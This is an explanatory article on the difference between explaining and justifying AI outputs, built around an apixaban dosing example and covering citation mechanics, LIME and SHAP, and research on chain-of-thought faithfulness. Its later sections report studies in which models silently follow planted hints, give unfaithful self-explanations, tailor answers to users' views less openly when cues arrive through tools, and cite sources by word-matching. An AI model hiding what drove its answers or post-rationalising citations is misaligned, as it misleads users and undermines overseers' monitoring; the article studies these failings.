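# Explainability and justifiability: how an AI system can defend its conclusions with evidence and citations

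## What is the difference between explaining an output and justifying it?

Explainability is the branch of artificial intelligence (AI) research that tries to show people why a system produced a particular output. Justifiability concerns whether the output deserves acceptance, by standards that don't depend on how the system computed it. Everyday English blurs the two. *Asking Why in AI*, an article on the older roots of the field, begins from the common definition of an explanation as a reason or justification for an action or belief. This does little harm when a person weighs the evidence and then acts on it, because one honest sentence can both explain and justify the action. With a machine, what caused an output can easily differ from what justifies it.

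Suppose a doctor asks an AI assistant how much apixaban, a drug that prevents blood clots, to give an 82-year-old woman who weighs 58 kg. She has nonvalvular atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat that can lead to a stroke. "Nonvalvular" means, roughly, that she doesn't have a mechanical or badly narrowed heart valve. The assistant is a large language model, a neural network trained on vast amounts of text to predict what comes next, and it can search a medical library. It recommends 2.5 mg twice daily, half the usual dose, and cites the drug's label.

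### Two accounts of the same advice

One way to explain this advice is to trace its causes. The network turned the doctor's question into numbers, passed them through many layers of arithmetic and computed a probability for every fragment of text that could come next. "2.5" got a higher probability than "5", and a full causal explanation would show why. The patient's age and weight may have produced this result together, or the age alone may have done so because the training text often mentions old people and low doses together. Or the network may have taken the figure from an earlier prescription in the patient's record.

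The other account starts from the patient. The US Food and Drug Administration's *Highlights of Prescribing Information* for Eliquis, the brand name of apixaban (revised April 2025), gives a dose of 5 mg twice daily for most patients with nonvalvular atrial fibrillation. The dose is reduced to 2.5 mg for patients with at least two of three characteristics: an age of 80 or over, a body weight of 60 kg or less, and a serum creatinine (a waste product that builds up in the blood when the kidneys work poorly) of 1.5 mg/dL or more. This patient meets the age and weight criteria, so her dose is 2.5 mg whatever her creatinine level.

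Her diagnosis affects the dose, although a short answer would probably leave it out. *Critical Analysis of Apixaban Dose Adjustment Criteria* (Vu, Qu and colleagues, 2021) points out that the criteria apply to atrial fibrillation and have no counterpart for clots in the veins. If the same woman had a clot in her leg, the label dose would be 10 mg twice daily for a week, then 5 mg twice daily. Other facts could overturn the recommendation even if the diagnosis is right. Active bleeding rules out the drug, and a patient on the 2.5 mg dose should not also take certain antifungal medicines, such as ketoconazole, which raise the amount of apixaban in the blood. Philosophers call such a fact a defeater, meaning that it contradicts the conclusion or breaks the link between the evidence and the conclusion.

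The two-of-three rule was part of the design of the ARISTOTLE trial, which randomised 18,201 patients to apixaban or to warfarin, an older anticoagulant. Strokes and related clots occurred at a rate of 1.27% a year on apixaban and 1.60% on warfarin. In *Clinical and Pharmacological Effects of Apixaban Dose Adjustment in the ARISTOTLE Trial*, Zeitouni, Giczewska and colleagues (2020) looked separately at the 751 patients who met two or more criteria and took the correct dose. They found no significant evidence that the reduced dose did worse against warfarin in these patients than the full dose did in everyone else. That is reassuring, but 751 patients is a small group in which to detect a difference. None of them could be randomised to 5 mg, so the trial shows much more about how 2.5 mg compares with warfarin than about how it compares with 5 mg. The patient's details and the label are enough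 to justify the claim that 2.5 mg is the label dose for her, but there is less evidence for the stronger claim that it is the best dose for her.

Nothing in this second account mentions a neural network. The same facts would favour 2.5 mg if a pharmacist had suggested it.

An *explanation* is a causal account of how a system produced an output. A *justification* consists of the facts, rules and evidence that show why people should accept the output, however it was produced. A justification is sound if its premises are true and together support the conclusion strongly enough to meet the standard that applies to the case. A conclusion with that much support is *warranted*. The difference between explanation and justification is easy to miss because people use "why" to ask for either. *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (Miller, 2018), a survey of philosophical and psychological research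 on explanation, cites the philosopher Daniel Dennett's observation that "why" can mean "how come?" or "what for?". For example, planets are round because of physics, whereas ball bearings are round because engineers had a reason to make them so.

The *faithfulness* of a system's account of its output is how closely it matches what actually produced that output. Its *plausibility* is how convincing it seems to a reader, whether or not it is faithful. Designers can have a motive to sacrifice faithfulness for plausibility. Miller notes that if the aim is to win a user's trust, a less likely but more convincing explanation may work better than the true cause, even though the user wanted to understand the decision.

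### Two older versions of the distinction

The philosopher of science Hans Reichenbach drew a similar distinction in *Experience and Prediction* (1938), between the context of discovery and the context of justification. He illustrated it by contrasting how a mathematician finds a theorem with how the mathematician presents it to the public. A reader can check the published proof without knowing about the false starts that came before it. Similarly, the chemist August Kekulé said that the ring structure of benzene came to him in a reverie about a snake biting its own tail, but chemists accept the structure because of how benzene behaves.

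Explanation and justification aren't completely separate, because how a conclusion was reached can affect how much the evidence for it is worth. A researcher who tries forty hypotheses on one set of data and publishes the one that fits has weaker support than a researcher who predicted the fit in advance, even if their papers look identical. Similarly, if the assistant copied 2.5 mg from an old prescription, the patient still weighs 58 kg and the label still favours the reduced dose, but the doctor can't count the assistant's agreement with that prescription as a second opinion.

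Philosophers of action distinguish between motivating and normative reasons. A motivating reason is the consideration in light of which somebody acted, and a normative reason is a consideration that counts in favour of the act. T. M. Scanlon draws a similar distinction in *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998), where he calls motivating reasons "operative" reasons. Suppose a doctor halves a patient's dose of apixaban only because the drug is expensive. The price explains the decision, while the patient's age and weight justify it, even though the doctor did not act on them. In *Practical Reality* (2000), Jonathan Dancy insists that the same consideration must be able to be both kinds of reason, since otherwise nobody could ever act for a good reason. Ideally, the facts that favour an AI system's answer are also the facts that produced it. Whether a language model has motivating reasons is an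 open question, but the comparison holds either way, because an output has causes and may have considerations in its favour, and these may or may not coincide.

### Faithful accounts and sound justifications

An account can be faithful or not, and the justification it offers can be sound or not, which gives four combinations. The table adds a second patient, an 82-year-old man with atrial fibrillation who weighs 75 kg and has normal creatinine. He meets one criterion, so his label dose is 5 mg.

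| | Sound justification | Unsound justification |
|---|---|---|
| **Faithful account** | The assistant counts the woman's criteria, finds two, recommends 2.5 mg and reports the count. | The assistant follows a rule of thumb, "over 80, half the dose", recommends 2.5 mg for the man and reports the rule of thumb. |
| **Unfaithful account** | The woman's age alone tips the assistant towards 2.5 mg. It then writes out the two-of-three rule as its reason. | The assistant copies 2.5 mg from an old prescription of the man's and writes that he meets two criteria. |

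People make the rule-of-thumb mistake, or something like it. *Apixaban Dose in Patients With Atrial Fibrillation and Acute Coronary Syndrome* reports on AUGUSTUS, a trial in which 2,290 patients took apixaban. Of the 229 who received the reduced dose, 139 did not qualify for it. Of those 139, 99 met no criterion and 40 met only one, which for 23 of them was age. The counts don't show why doctors reduced the dose, but some may have thought that being over 80 was reason enough. However, *Apixaban 5 and 2.5 mg twice-daily versus warfarin for stroke prevention* cites a further analysis of ARISTOTLE which suggested that 5 mg is appropriate for patients with only one criterion.

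A faithful account of a bad method at least exposes the method, so any pharmacist who reads "over 80, half the dose" can see what went wrong. The false reason given for the copied prescription takes slightly more work to catch, because someone has to check it against the weight and creatinine in the man's record.

An unfaithful account can be troublesome when it gives a sound justification. Every statement in it about the woman and the label is true, and the dose is right, so a doctor who checks each line will find nothing to correct. But the system then halves the man's dose too, because of the same association between old age and low doses. A sound justification can show that one answer is right while revealing very little about what the system will do with the next patient. People disagree about how much that matters and how well anyone can test whether a network's stated account is faithful.

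### A claim, a system or a decision

People who ask whether the assistant's advice is "justified" may mean different things, and evidence that answers one person's question can be no help with another's.

If the doctor wants to justify the claim that 2.5 mg twice daily is the label dose for this patient, the label and the patient's age, weight and diagnosis are enough.

A hospital that wants its doctors to accept the assistant's doses without checking the label each time has to justify relying on the system. The evidence for that is the system's reliability, meaning how often it is right on the relevant kind of case. Accuracy across all cases can be misleading. In AUGUSTUS, only 98 of the 2,290 apixaban patients met the criteria for the lower dose. A program that always answered "5 mg" would have agreed with the criteria for about 96% of the patients, but it would have been wrong for every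 patient who, like the woman of 82, met the criteria for the lower dose. *Human-Centric Justification of Machine Learning Predictions* (2017) also addresses reliance, arguing that a prediction is of limited use to people who cannot justify their trust in it.

Prescribing the drug is a decision about a person, and it needs more than a correct dose. The patient can refuse, or ask for reasons and dispute them, and somebody has to answer for the outcome. *Explanation in Human-AI Systems* (Mueller, Hoffman and colleagues, 2019), a review for the US defence research agency DARPA, cites the computer scientist Ed Felten's point that people may fully understand how an algorithm works and still want to know how its results fit a legal or moral code. *Bridging the Transparency Gap* (Gyevnar, Ferguson and Schafer, 2023), a comparison of explainability research with European law, separates trustworthiness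 from accountability for a related reason. A trustworthy system gives users good grounds to accept an output as correct, while an accountable one lets them assign blame if the output turns out to be wrong.

Justifying a claim does not automatically justify relying on the system that made it or acting on it, and the same holds in the other directions. A doctor who checks the drug label can justify the claim about the dose even if the assistant has a terrible record. Relying on a system that is right 99 times in 100 may be reasonable, but some of its answers will still be false. Even when 2.5 mg is the correct label dose, nobody may give it to a patient who has decided against anticoagulants.

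### How an assistant comes to cite a source

The assistant in the example also cited the label. Most systems that do this use retrieval-augmented generation, in which software fetches documents for the question and the language model answers from them. The details vary, but a typical system works like this:

1. Before anyone asks anything, software cuts each document in the library into passages, often a few hundred words long. A separate network converts each passage into a vector, a list of numbers, in such a way that texts on similar subjects get similar lists.
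2. When the doctor's question arrives, the same network converts it into a vector $q$. The software compares $q$ with the vector $p$ of each passage, commonly by the cosine of the angle between them, $\frac{q \cdot p}{\lVert q \rVert \, \lVert p \rVert}$, which approaches 1 as the two point the same way. It keeps the handful of passages with the highest scores. Many systems combine this with an ordinary keyword search.
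3. The software places those passages in the model's input next to the question, each with an identifying number.
4. The model writes the answer one fragment at a time. Each fragment depends on the question, on the passages and on whatever the network absorbed in training, and nothing in the process keeps these influences apart.
5. The system attaches sources. In some designs the model writes the passage numbers as it goes along, so that the citation is itself a piece of predicted text. In others a separate program takes the finished sentences and searches for passages that match them.

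A deep research agent is a language model that searches many sources and writes a cited report. It searches and reads repeatedly, choosing its own search terms as it goes.

The cosine score measures similarity of subject, so a passage can score well without answering the question. The FDA label also sets a dose of 2.5 mg twice daily for preventing clots after a hip or knee replacement. A passage about knee surgery could easily score well on the doctor's question and supply the correct number from a rule that doesn't apply. Cutting documents into passages can also separate a rule from the condition it applies to. In the full text of the label, the two-of-three rule appears under a heading that contains the words "nonvalvular atrial fibrillation". If the cut falls between them, one passage has the dose and three criteria but not the only condition they apply to. Given that passage and a patient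 with a clot in her leg, a model could quote the label word for word and still recommend the wrong treatment.

Readers of a footnote normally assume that the answer came from the cited source (*provenance*) and that the source shows the claim to be true (*support*). Provenance belongs with explanation, since it concerns what produced the answer, and support belongs with justification. A citation can have either one without the other. If an assistant took its 2.5 mg figure from the knee-surgery passage and cites that passage, the citation has provenance without support. If the network instead learned the two-of-three rule in training, wrote the answer from memory and then found the label to go with it, the citation has support without provenance. The second case is an example of *post-rationalisation*, which means producing an answer first and attaching reasons or sources afterwards. Systems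 that match sources to finished sentences do this by design, and human authors sometimes do it too.

To check support, the doctor reads the label alongside the patient's record. She needs both because the label can confirm the dosing rule but not the patient's weight. Checking provenance requires intervening in the system, for instance by removing the passage to see whether the answer changes. Support is what matters to a doctor treating one patient, but provenance starts to matter when the source changes. If the FDA revised the criteria, an assistant that actually used the label would follow the revision, while one that answered from memory might keep recommending the old dose with a link to the new label.

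### How the distinction entered AI

AI researchers encountered the difference with another heart drug, digitalis, which strengthens and steadies the heartbeat but has only a small gap between a helpful dose and a poisonous one. In the 1970s a group at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) built the Digitalis Therapy Advisor, an expert system, which is a program that applies rules drawn from specialists. William Swartout described the problem with its explanations in an MIT report, *Producing Explanations and Justifications of Expert Consulting Programs* (1981), and developed his solution in a 1983 paper on a system called XPLAIN.

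*XPLAIN* (Swartout, 1983) describes a trial in the spring of 1979 in which medical students and fellows used the Advisor and asked questions aloud, which Swartout tried to answer. Some asked how the program calculated a figure. Others wanted a justification, such as the subject who asked why they should temporarily reduce the dose before surgery, which can make a patient more sensitive to digitalis. The Advisor could only explain its calculations, which it did by translating its own code into English. For example, it said it had set "the factor of reduction due to myxedema to 0.67", myxedema being a severe thyroid deficiency. This explanation was accurate because it came directly from the code, but it gave a doctor no medical reason for the number. Swartout compared this to baking a cake from a recipe without knowing what the baking powder is for. The programmers had needed the medical knowledge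 to write the code, but they left it out of the program because the code could run without it.

Programmers could write justifications by hand and store them beside the code. But he objected that someone could then change the code and forget to update the text, so the program's justifications would describe things it no longer did.

XPLAIN avoided this problem by writing the advisor program itself, using causal facts about the heart and general principles of treatment. One principle was that a patient should get less of a drug if they have a factor that worsens its harmful effects. XPLAIN started from the goal "administer digitalis", broke it into increasingly specific steps, and recorded which facts and principles had led to each one. When the finished program asked for the patient's potassium level and the doctor typed "why?", it used this record to reply that low potassium and digitalis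 both make the heart more prone to a dangerous change of rhythm, so it would lower the dose if potassium was low. The same knowledge had produced the step and justified it, as in Dancy's happy case. The justification still depended on the accuracy of the causal facts that people had entered.

Swartout treated justification as one kind of explanation, and later writers mostly did the same when machine learning revived the subject. Biran and Cotton (2017), in *Explanation and justification in machine learning*, surveyed work under both names. Miller credits them with the now familiar definition that a justification explains why a decision is good, without necessarily describing how the system reached it. Gyevnar and colleagues adopt this definition and give the example of a self-driving car that stops for a pedestrian. The car's software might justify the stop as lawful and safe and leave out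 how it turned camera images into braking. *Explaining Explanations in AI* (2018) objects that machine learning had "re-purposed" the word "explanation", which had a fairly well-defined meaning in law, philosophy and the social sciences.

A present-day assistant has neither the readable code of the Digitalis Advisor nor the record that XPLAIN kept. Training adjusts billions of numbers until the network predicts text well, without recording a medical reason for any of them. Anyone who wants to know what made this assistant write "2.5" has to work it out afterwards.

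## Can we find out why a model gave the answer it gave?

Suppose somebody claims that the 82-year-old woman's weight led the assistant to write "2.5". The claim implies that the assistant would have written something else if she had weighed more, and anyone with access to the assistant can test this by changing the weight and asking again. Most of what researchers know about the causes of a model's answers comes from experiments like this. They have looked for causes in the model's inputs, its written reasoning, the activity inside its network and the documents it cites.

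### Which inputs mattered

Feature attribution gives each input a share of the responsibility for an output. LIME, short for "local interpretable model-agnostic explanations", is one of the best-known methods. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin published it in 2016. It treats the model as a black box and builds a simple imitation of it around a single case. Babic, Cohen and Savulescu (2026), in *Justifiability and AI*, use the example of Steve, whose loan application a model has turned down. To explain the refusal, LIME works roughly like this:

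1. Software makes many altered copies of Steve's application, with different incomes, debts and so on.
2. It runs the lender's model on every copy and records the results.
3. It gives each copy a weight, which is larger the more closely the copy resembles Steve's real application.
4. It fits a linear formula (a constant, plus a coefficient times income, plus a coefficient times debt, and so on) that reproduces the results as well as possible, with errors on the heavily weighted copies counting most.

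If $f$ is the lender's model, $g$ the linear formula and $\pi(z)$ the weight of copy $z$, the software chooses the $g$ that minimises $\sum_z \pi(z)\,(f(z)-g(z))^2$, usually with a penalty for using too many inputs. The coefficients of $g$ are the explanation. A large positive coefficient on income means that, for applicants similar to Steve, a higher income would have helped.

Babic and colleagues call this a rationalisation. The coefficients that fit Steve will not fit another applicant, because a straight line that touches a curve at one point can't follow it everywhere. "Rationalisation" seems a little harsh, since the formula summarises how the lender's model responded to real tests. But the summary depends on how much the altered copies differ from the original. For example, a program might apply the two-of-three apixaban rule exactly. If LIME varies the woman's weight by a kilogram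 either way, she stays under 60 kg, the dose never changes, and weight gets a coefficient of zero. If it varies her weight by 20 kg, weight matters a great deal. Both results are accurate for the range of weights they cover, but a doctor who sees only one of them could easily draw the wrong conclusion.

Changing one input at a time has another weakness. If a patient is over 80, weighs under 60 kg and also has high creatinine, altering any one of these leaves the dose at 2.5 mg, so none of them seems to matter. SHAP, which Lundberg and Lee introduced in 2017, deals with this by borrowing the Shapley value from cooperative game theory, where it divides a joint cost or gain among the people who produced it. Babic and colleagues illustrate the idea with a shared taxi. Alice has a better passenger rating than Bob, so the ride costs 10 dollars for Alice alone, 15 dollars for Bob alone and 20 dollars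 for both. The share of participant $i$ is

$$\phi_i=\sum_{S\subseteq N\setminus\{i\}}\frac{|S|!\,(|N|-|S|-1)!}{|N|!}\,\bigl[v(S\cup\{i\})-v(S)\bigr]$$

where $N$ is the set of all participants, $S$ is any group that leaves out $i$, and $v(S)$ is what that group would pay. The term in square brackets is the extra cost when $i$ joins the group. The fraction is the proportion of all possible joining orders in which exactly the members of $S$ come before $i$. With two people there are only two orders. If Alice comes first she adds 10 dollars, and if she comes second she adds 20 − 15 = 5 dollars, so her share is ½ × 10 + ½ × 5 = 7.50 dollars. Bob's is ½ × 15 + ½ × 10 = 12.50 dollars, and the two shares add up to the fare.

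In SHAP, the inputs correspond to the passengers and the model's output to the fare. An input can't be absent, so the software substitutes a value from some comparison case. Suppose the comparison case for the dosing program is a 60-year-old who weighs 80 kg and has normal creatinine, and the output is 1 for the reduced dose and 0 for the full one. The woman's age or weight alone produces 0, but the two together produce 1. Her age and weight therefore get ½ each, and her creatinine gets 0. For the patient who meets all three criteria, each input gets ⅓.

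These shares are fair, but they don't show which rule the program follows. A faulty program that ignored creatinine and reduced the dose only for patients who were both old and light would produce the same shares for the woman. But an 82-year-old who weighs 75 kg and has a creatinine of 1.6 mg/dL qualifies for the lower dose, and the faulty program would give that patient the full one.

The calculation also requires much more computation as inputs are added, because $n$ inputs form $2^n$ groups, which is over a billion for 30 inputs. SHAP therefore approximates the result. With a language model, the inputs are the words of a prompt, and removing one word can change the meaning of the others.

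### What the model writes before it answers

Sarkar (2024), in *Large Language Models Cannot Explain Themselves*, argues that asking a model for its reasons can't reveal why it gave an answer. When a user asks for an explanation, the system runs the model again and predicts more text, without consulting any record of the computation that produced the first answer. The paper makes a conceptual argument and reports no experiment of its own, but it correctly describes what happens when a model explains an answer it has already given.

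A chain of thought is the reasoning text that a model writes before its answer. Each part of the answer depends on all the text before it, including the reasoning, so the reasoning can help cause the answer. But the network also does a great deal of computation that never appears as text, and the real cause may be in that computation.

Researchers usually test this by asking a model a multiple-choice question, then asking it again with a hint that points to a particular option. If the model switches to that option, the hint very probably caused the switch, and the researchers check whether the model's reasoning mentions it. Turpin, Michael and colleagues did this in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023) with GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0, both long since superseded. In one version they reordered the options in the worked examples so that the right answer was always "(A)". In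 another, the user suggested an answer. Accuracy on 13 reasoning tasks fell by as much as 36 percentage points. According to the review *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (2026), the models wrote detailed arguments for the wrong answers and almost never mentioned the bias.

Those models wrote out their reasoning because a prompt told them to. Developers later trained "reasoning models" to work through problems at length, which might have made the text a more accurate account of how they reached their answers. In 2025, Chen, Benton and colleagues at Anthropic tested two of them, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1, with six kinds of hint. When a model used a hint, Claude's reasoning mentioned it 25% of the time on average and DeepSeek's 39%. The rates for individual kinds of hint were often lower, and *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) quotes the result as less than 20%.

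Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, object that these tests rely on a weakness that better models will lose. If a model ignores planted hints, the test reveals nothing about its reasoning. Models may eventually stop following such hints, but they hadn't by October 2026, when Dhoot, Hao and Roe (2026), in *CoTs remain monitorable when being unfaithful requires computation*, tested eleven models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8. They gave each model 60 graduate-level science questions that it could usually answer correctly, and hid a wrong answer in the metadata around each question. All eleven gave the planted answer more often than chance would explain. To measure concealment, the researchers counted how often a model gave the planted answer without mentioning the hint, and subtracted how often it chose that answer with no hint. The difference ranged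 from 3 percentage points for gpt-oss-120b and Nemotron3-120B to 38 points for GPT-5.5.

They then replaced the simple hint with one that the model had to decode, such as arithmetic whose result pointed to the wrong option. Concealed use fell close to zero for most models. Claude Opus 4.8 still followed many of these harder hints, but it almost always disclosed them. The likely reason is that a model that can't do a calculation silently has to do it in the text, where anyone can read it. Dhoot and colleagues say their experiment can't rule out that models are instead less willing to follow a hint once they have to spell it out.

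If the first reason is right, written reasoning is most likely to reveal a cause when applying it takes difficult reasoning. In the apixaban case, "old patient, low dose" takes hardly any, so the written reasoning is less likely to reveal it.

The exact percentages deserve some caution. *Lie to Me* (2026) used two automatic graders to judge whether models acknowledged their hints, and the graders gave overall rates of 69.7% and 82.6%. Their results differed most, by 43 points, for hints that appealed to the user's own opinion. Comparing Anthropic's 25% with the 38 points for GPT-5.5 also can't show whether models are getting better or worse, because the first is a share of the answers that followed a hint and the second is a share of all the questions.

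Where the hint appears also affects how often a model's reasoning acknowledges its influence. Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues*, gave 15 open-weight models (models whose parameters anyone can download) questions on which people disagree, such as how a county board should vote on resettling Afghan refugees. Each prompt also contained evidence of the user's leanings. The same text appeared sometimes in the user's message and sometimes in the result of a tool call, as a retrieved document would. Among the answers that matched the user's leanings, the researchers counted how many came with reasoning that recorded a decision to tailor the answer. For every model, the proportion was lower when the evidence came through the tool. The gap ranged from 8 percentage points for GLM 5.2 to 77 for OLMo 3.1-32B,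 and telling the models that someone would monitor their reasoning did not reliably close it.

An answer can match a user's politics by coincidence. Gema and colleagues made this less likely by counting only scenarios in which the same model took no firm side without the cue. If the pattern extends from political leanings to facts, it is a problem for assistants that search a library, because everything they retrieve comes through a tool.

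Besides the evidence from planted hints, *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* describes multi-step maths problems in which a model makes an error in its written steps but still gives the right answer. Following those steps would lead to a different answer, so they can't be the whole computation. In September 2026, OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning had become less monitorable, meaning that an observer reading it is less able to detect what the model is doing.

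### Looking inside the network

A developer can record every number a network computes on the way to an answer, but the numbers have no labels. Interpretability researchers try to supply labels by finding patterns of activity that correspond to recognisable concepts, then tracing how one pattern influences the next.

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic, 2025) contains the best-known comparison between a model's stated reasoning and the activity behind it. The researchers traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. One pathway estimated the size of the result. Another worked out only the last digit, from the fact that a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 ends in 5. Combining the two gave 95. When the researchers asked the model how it got the answer, it described the schoolbook method of adding 6 and 9, carrying the 1, then adding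 the tens.

The schoolbook account is unfaithful, but it is still a good justification, because anyone who adds 6 and 9 and carries the 1 will see that 95 is right. The model presumably learned the description from the many explanations of addition in its training text, and separately learned a way to add. Nothing in training forced the two to agree. How often such mismatches occur with more serious questions is unknown, because this kind of tracing takes a lot of expert work and a two-digit sum is about as simple as a question gets.

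Several groups have since tried to automate the check. One tool is a probe, a small classifier trained to detect a particular fact from a network's internal activity. *Knowledge Knows, Verbalization Tells* (Mirtaheri and Belkin, 2026) uses probes to predict whether a model will use a planted hint. Probes applied before the model wrote any reasoning were as accurate as a language model that read the entire chain of thought, and probes applied afterward were more accurate. So the activity contains information about the hint that the text leaves out, or at least that that language model didn't extract from it. In *Verbalising Model's Computation for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness Detection*, Wang, He and colleagues (2026) translate the activity at each layer of the network into words as the model writes, then train a classifier on the results to flag where the written reasoning departs from the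 computation.

A model can describe its behaviour accurately without drawing on the process that produced it. *Identifying Introspection From the Inside* (2026) separates faithfulness, which it measures as the match between a model's reports and its behaviour, from what it calls grounding, which requires the report to come from the same internal process that does the task. In one of its experiments, a model learned to make a certain kind of decision, and its reports about its own decisions came to match its behaviour with a correlation of 0.83, although nobody had trained it to report on itself. The correlation can't show whether the reports draw on the decision process or on separate knowledge of how such decisions usually go, because either could produce accurate reports.

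The most discouraging result so far comes from Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?* They built a system that looks for odd behaviour in a model's responses to ordinary prompts, then edits each prompt, usually 5 to 15 times, and measures whether the behaviour goes away. This produced a large set of edits with known effects. They then gave Claude Opus 4.8 a transcript and one of these edits and asked it to predict whether the edit would change the behaviour. In some runs, Opus could also use one of three tools that read the target model's internal activity and describe it in words. None of the tools improved its predictions for either of the two target models, and the result was the same when GPT-5.5 or Gemini 3.1 Pro made the predictions.

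Karvonen and colleagues offer a plausible explanation for the failure. The tools usually detected both the relevant feature of the prompt and the behaviour, but not the link between them. One tool's output explicitly described a causal link for only 0.6% of the edits that changed the behaviour. The same kinds of tools had done well in earlier tests, where researchers deliberately trained a strange habit into a model and the habit showed up as an out-of-place concept. An ordinary mistake, by contrast, has an ordinary cause that is already visible in the prompt. Karvonen and colleagues also barred the tools from altering the network's activity, because that would come close to running the experiment whose result they wanted Opus to predict. The result is therefore evidence against finding causes by reading a network's activity, but much weaker evidence against finding them by tracing or altering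 it.

### Whether the answer came from the cited source

A citation is also a small explanation, in that it is supposed to show where a statement came from. *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (Wallat, Heuss and colleagues, 2024), on retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), proposes two main conditions for a faithful citation. The cited document must support the statement, and it must have had a causal effect on the statement. The paper derives two tests from these conditions. If someone alters the relevant information in the cited document, the model should change its answer or rely on something else. If someone adds irrelevant material elsewhere, the citation should not change.

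Their experiment applies the second test. They had Cohere's Command R+, a 104-billion-parameter model trained to cite sources, answer questions from five retrieved passages. They then took a few words from a cited statement, such as "Emperor penguin", added them to the end of a passage that the model had not cited for that statement, and ran the model again. The added words alone are not evidence, so a citation that moves to the altered passage suggests that the model was matching words. The citation moved in 12% of cases when the altered passage came from an unrelated document, 57% when the passage was relevant but uncited, and 55% when the model had already cited it for something else.

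The 55% is hard to interpret, because a passage that the model has already cited may well be cited again whatever anyone adds to it. Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, repeated the probe in September 2026 with the control that it lacked. They compare how often the model cites a passage with the planted words and without them:

$$\text{attributable rate} = P(\text{cite} \mid \text{planted}) - P(\text{cite} \mid \text{not planted})$$

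For relevant but uncited passages, they could work out the control rate in advance. Removing the planted words restores the original prompt exactly, and their model gives the same answer to the same prompt because it always picks the most probable next fragment. They had chosen the passage because that answer didn't cite it for the claim, so the control rate is zero. For passages that the model had already cited elsewhere, the control rate is 100% if one counts a citation anywhere in the answer. The planted rate on that count was between 79% and 90%, which is high but below the control rate, so subtracting the control gives a negative number.

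In one of Khan and Bhuyan's cases, the model correctly answered that Heath Ledger played the Joker in *The Dark Knight* and cited an article about Ledger. They then pasted only four words of that answer into the plot summary of a Batman cartoon, which mentions neither Ledger nor the film. The model gave the same answer but cited the cartoon's summary, although the Ledger article was still available to it.

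Their base model was Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which has 7 billion parameters. They also tested three search agents that other groups had trained from it by reinforcement learning, in which a program rewards the agent when its final answer matches the known one. The table gives the attributable rates for relevant but uncited passages on four sets of questions.

| Questions | Base model | Search-R1 | ReSearch | R-Search |
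|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions (Wikipedia) | 14.0% | 12.8% | 14.1% | 14.7% |
| QAMPARI (Wikipedia) | 9.1% | 13.4% | 7.5% | 12.2% |
| HAGRID (Wikipedia) | 14.8% | 13.8% | 13.6% | 18.6% |
| RAGTruth (web pages) | 2.9% | 4.1% | 3.6% | 5.9% |

Khan and Bhuyan summarise the Wikipedia results as about one citation in seven, which fits Natural Questions and HAGRID but is too high for QAMPARI, where the figure is one in eleven. Training on correct answers brought no measurable improvement. The only statistically significant difference from the base model was a 3-point decline for R-Search on RAGTruth. This isn't very surprising, since an agent that finds the right answer but cites the wrong passage still gets the full reward.

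The study could detect a change of about 7 percentage points but could easily have missed a smaller one, such as a fall from 14% to 10%. All four models are small by the standards of 2026. The researchers also gave every model the same five passages, but the agents had learned to run their own searches and might cite differently when they search for themselves.

The 57% and 14% figures were measured differently, so the drop between them doesn't show progress or the effect of the control. Wallat and colleagues counted only the cases in which the original statement reappeared in the new answer, which were 63 to 70% of the total. Without that condition, their 57% could fall to between 36% and 40%, still far above 14%. The rest of the gap probably comes from the different models, prompts and planted phrases.

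There is also some doubt about what the probe detects. When a citation moves to the cartoon passage, word-matching has clearly influenced the choice of citation, but the answer didn't necessarily come from memory. The model may have read "Heath Ledger" in the Ledger article both times and then attached the wrong number. Khan and Bhuyan also acknowledge that the planted words really are in the doctored passage, so a model instructed to answer from the passages might legitimately cite it. They didn't check any cases by hand to see how often this explanation applies. A citation that stays the same doesn't prove that the answer came from the cited passage either, since a model could answer from memory and then choose its source more carefully.

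The other test that Wallat and colleagues propose, altering the cited document, would show more about where the answer came from. Someone could change the weight limit in the passage from the apixaban label from 60 kg to 50 kg, so that the woman meets only one criterion. If the assistant still recommended 2.5 mg and cited the edited passage, the dose must have come from somewhere else.

### Shortcuts and the next case

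If we find the true cause of a model's answer, we can predict what the model will do with inputs nobody has tried yet. Karvonen and colleagues investigated a programming mistake by Gemma-3-27B, an open-weight model from Google. A user had asked it to explain a script with a function that picks a random number. The function's two inputs were named "max" and "min", but the arithmetic didn't use them as a maximum and a minimum. For the inputs 10 and 2, the code gives a number from 2 to 11, but Gemma gave the range as 2 to 9. It made this mistake in 26 of 30 attempts, but only once in 30 when the researchers renamed the inputs "a" and "b" and left the arithmetic alone.

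So Gemma was relying largely on the names. This shortcut gives correct results when programmers choose sensible names, as they usually do, and a justification for Gemma's description of the code would then be sound. But we need the causal account to know that Gemma is likely to have trouble with badly named code.

Mayne and colleagues turn this into a measure of faithfulness. They give a second model, the predictor, a question and the first model's answer, and ask it how the first model will answer a slightly different question. Then they show the predictor the first model's own explanation and ask again. Their score is the proportion of the possible improvement that the explanation delivers:

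$$\frac{\text{accuracy with explanation} - \text{accuracy without}}{1 - \text{accuracy without}}$$

If the predictor is right 70% of the time without the explanation and 79% with it, the score is 9/30, or 30%. Across 18 models and 7,000 pairs of questions, on subjects such as heart disease, income and moral dilemmas, scores ranged from 11% to 37%. A model's explanations of its own answers also helped more than explanations from a different model that had given the same answers. The advantage was only 1.7 to 4.3 points, but it counts against Sarkar's view that a self-explanation can't reflect the process behind the answer. The matter isn't settled, though, because Karvonen and colleagues found no such advantage when they trained two small models to predict the effects of prompt edits on themselves and on each other.

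Some explanations made the predictions worse. Between 5% and 15% of explanations, depending on the model, led all five of the predictors that Mayne and colleagues used to the wrong answer. In one case, GPT-5.2 had to decide whether a car should carry straight on and kill four men or swerve and kill four women. It chose to carry on, explaining that because the numbers were equal, it would follow the principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and the women, it chose to swerve. Many people who saw only the first answer would accept the stated principle as a respectable reason for it.

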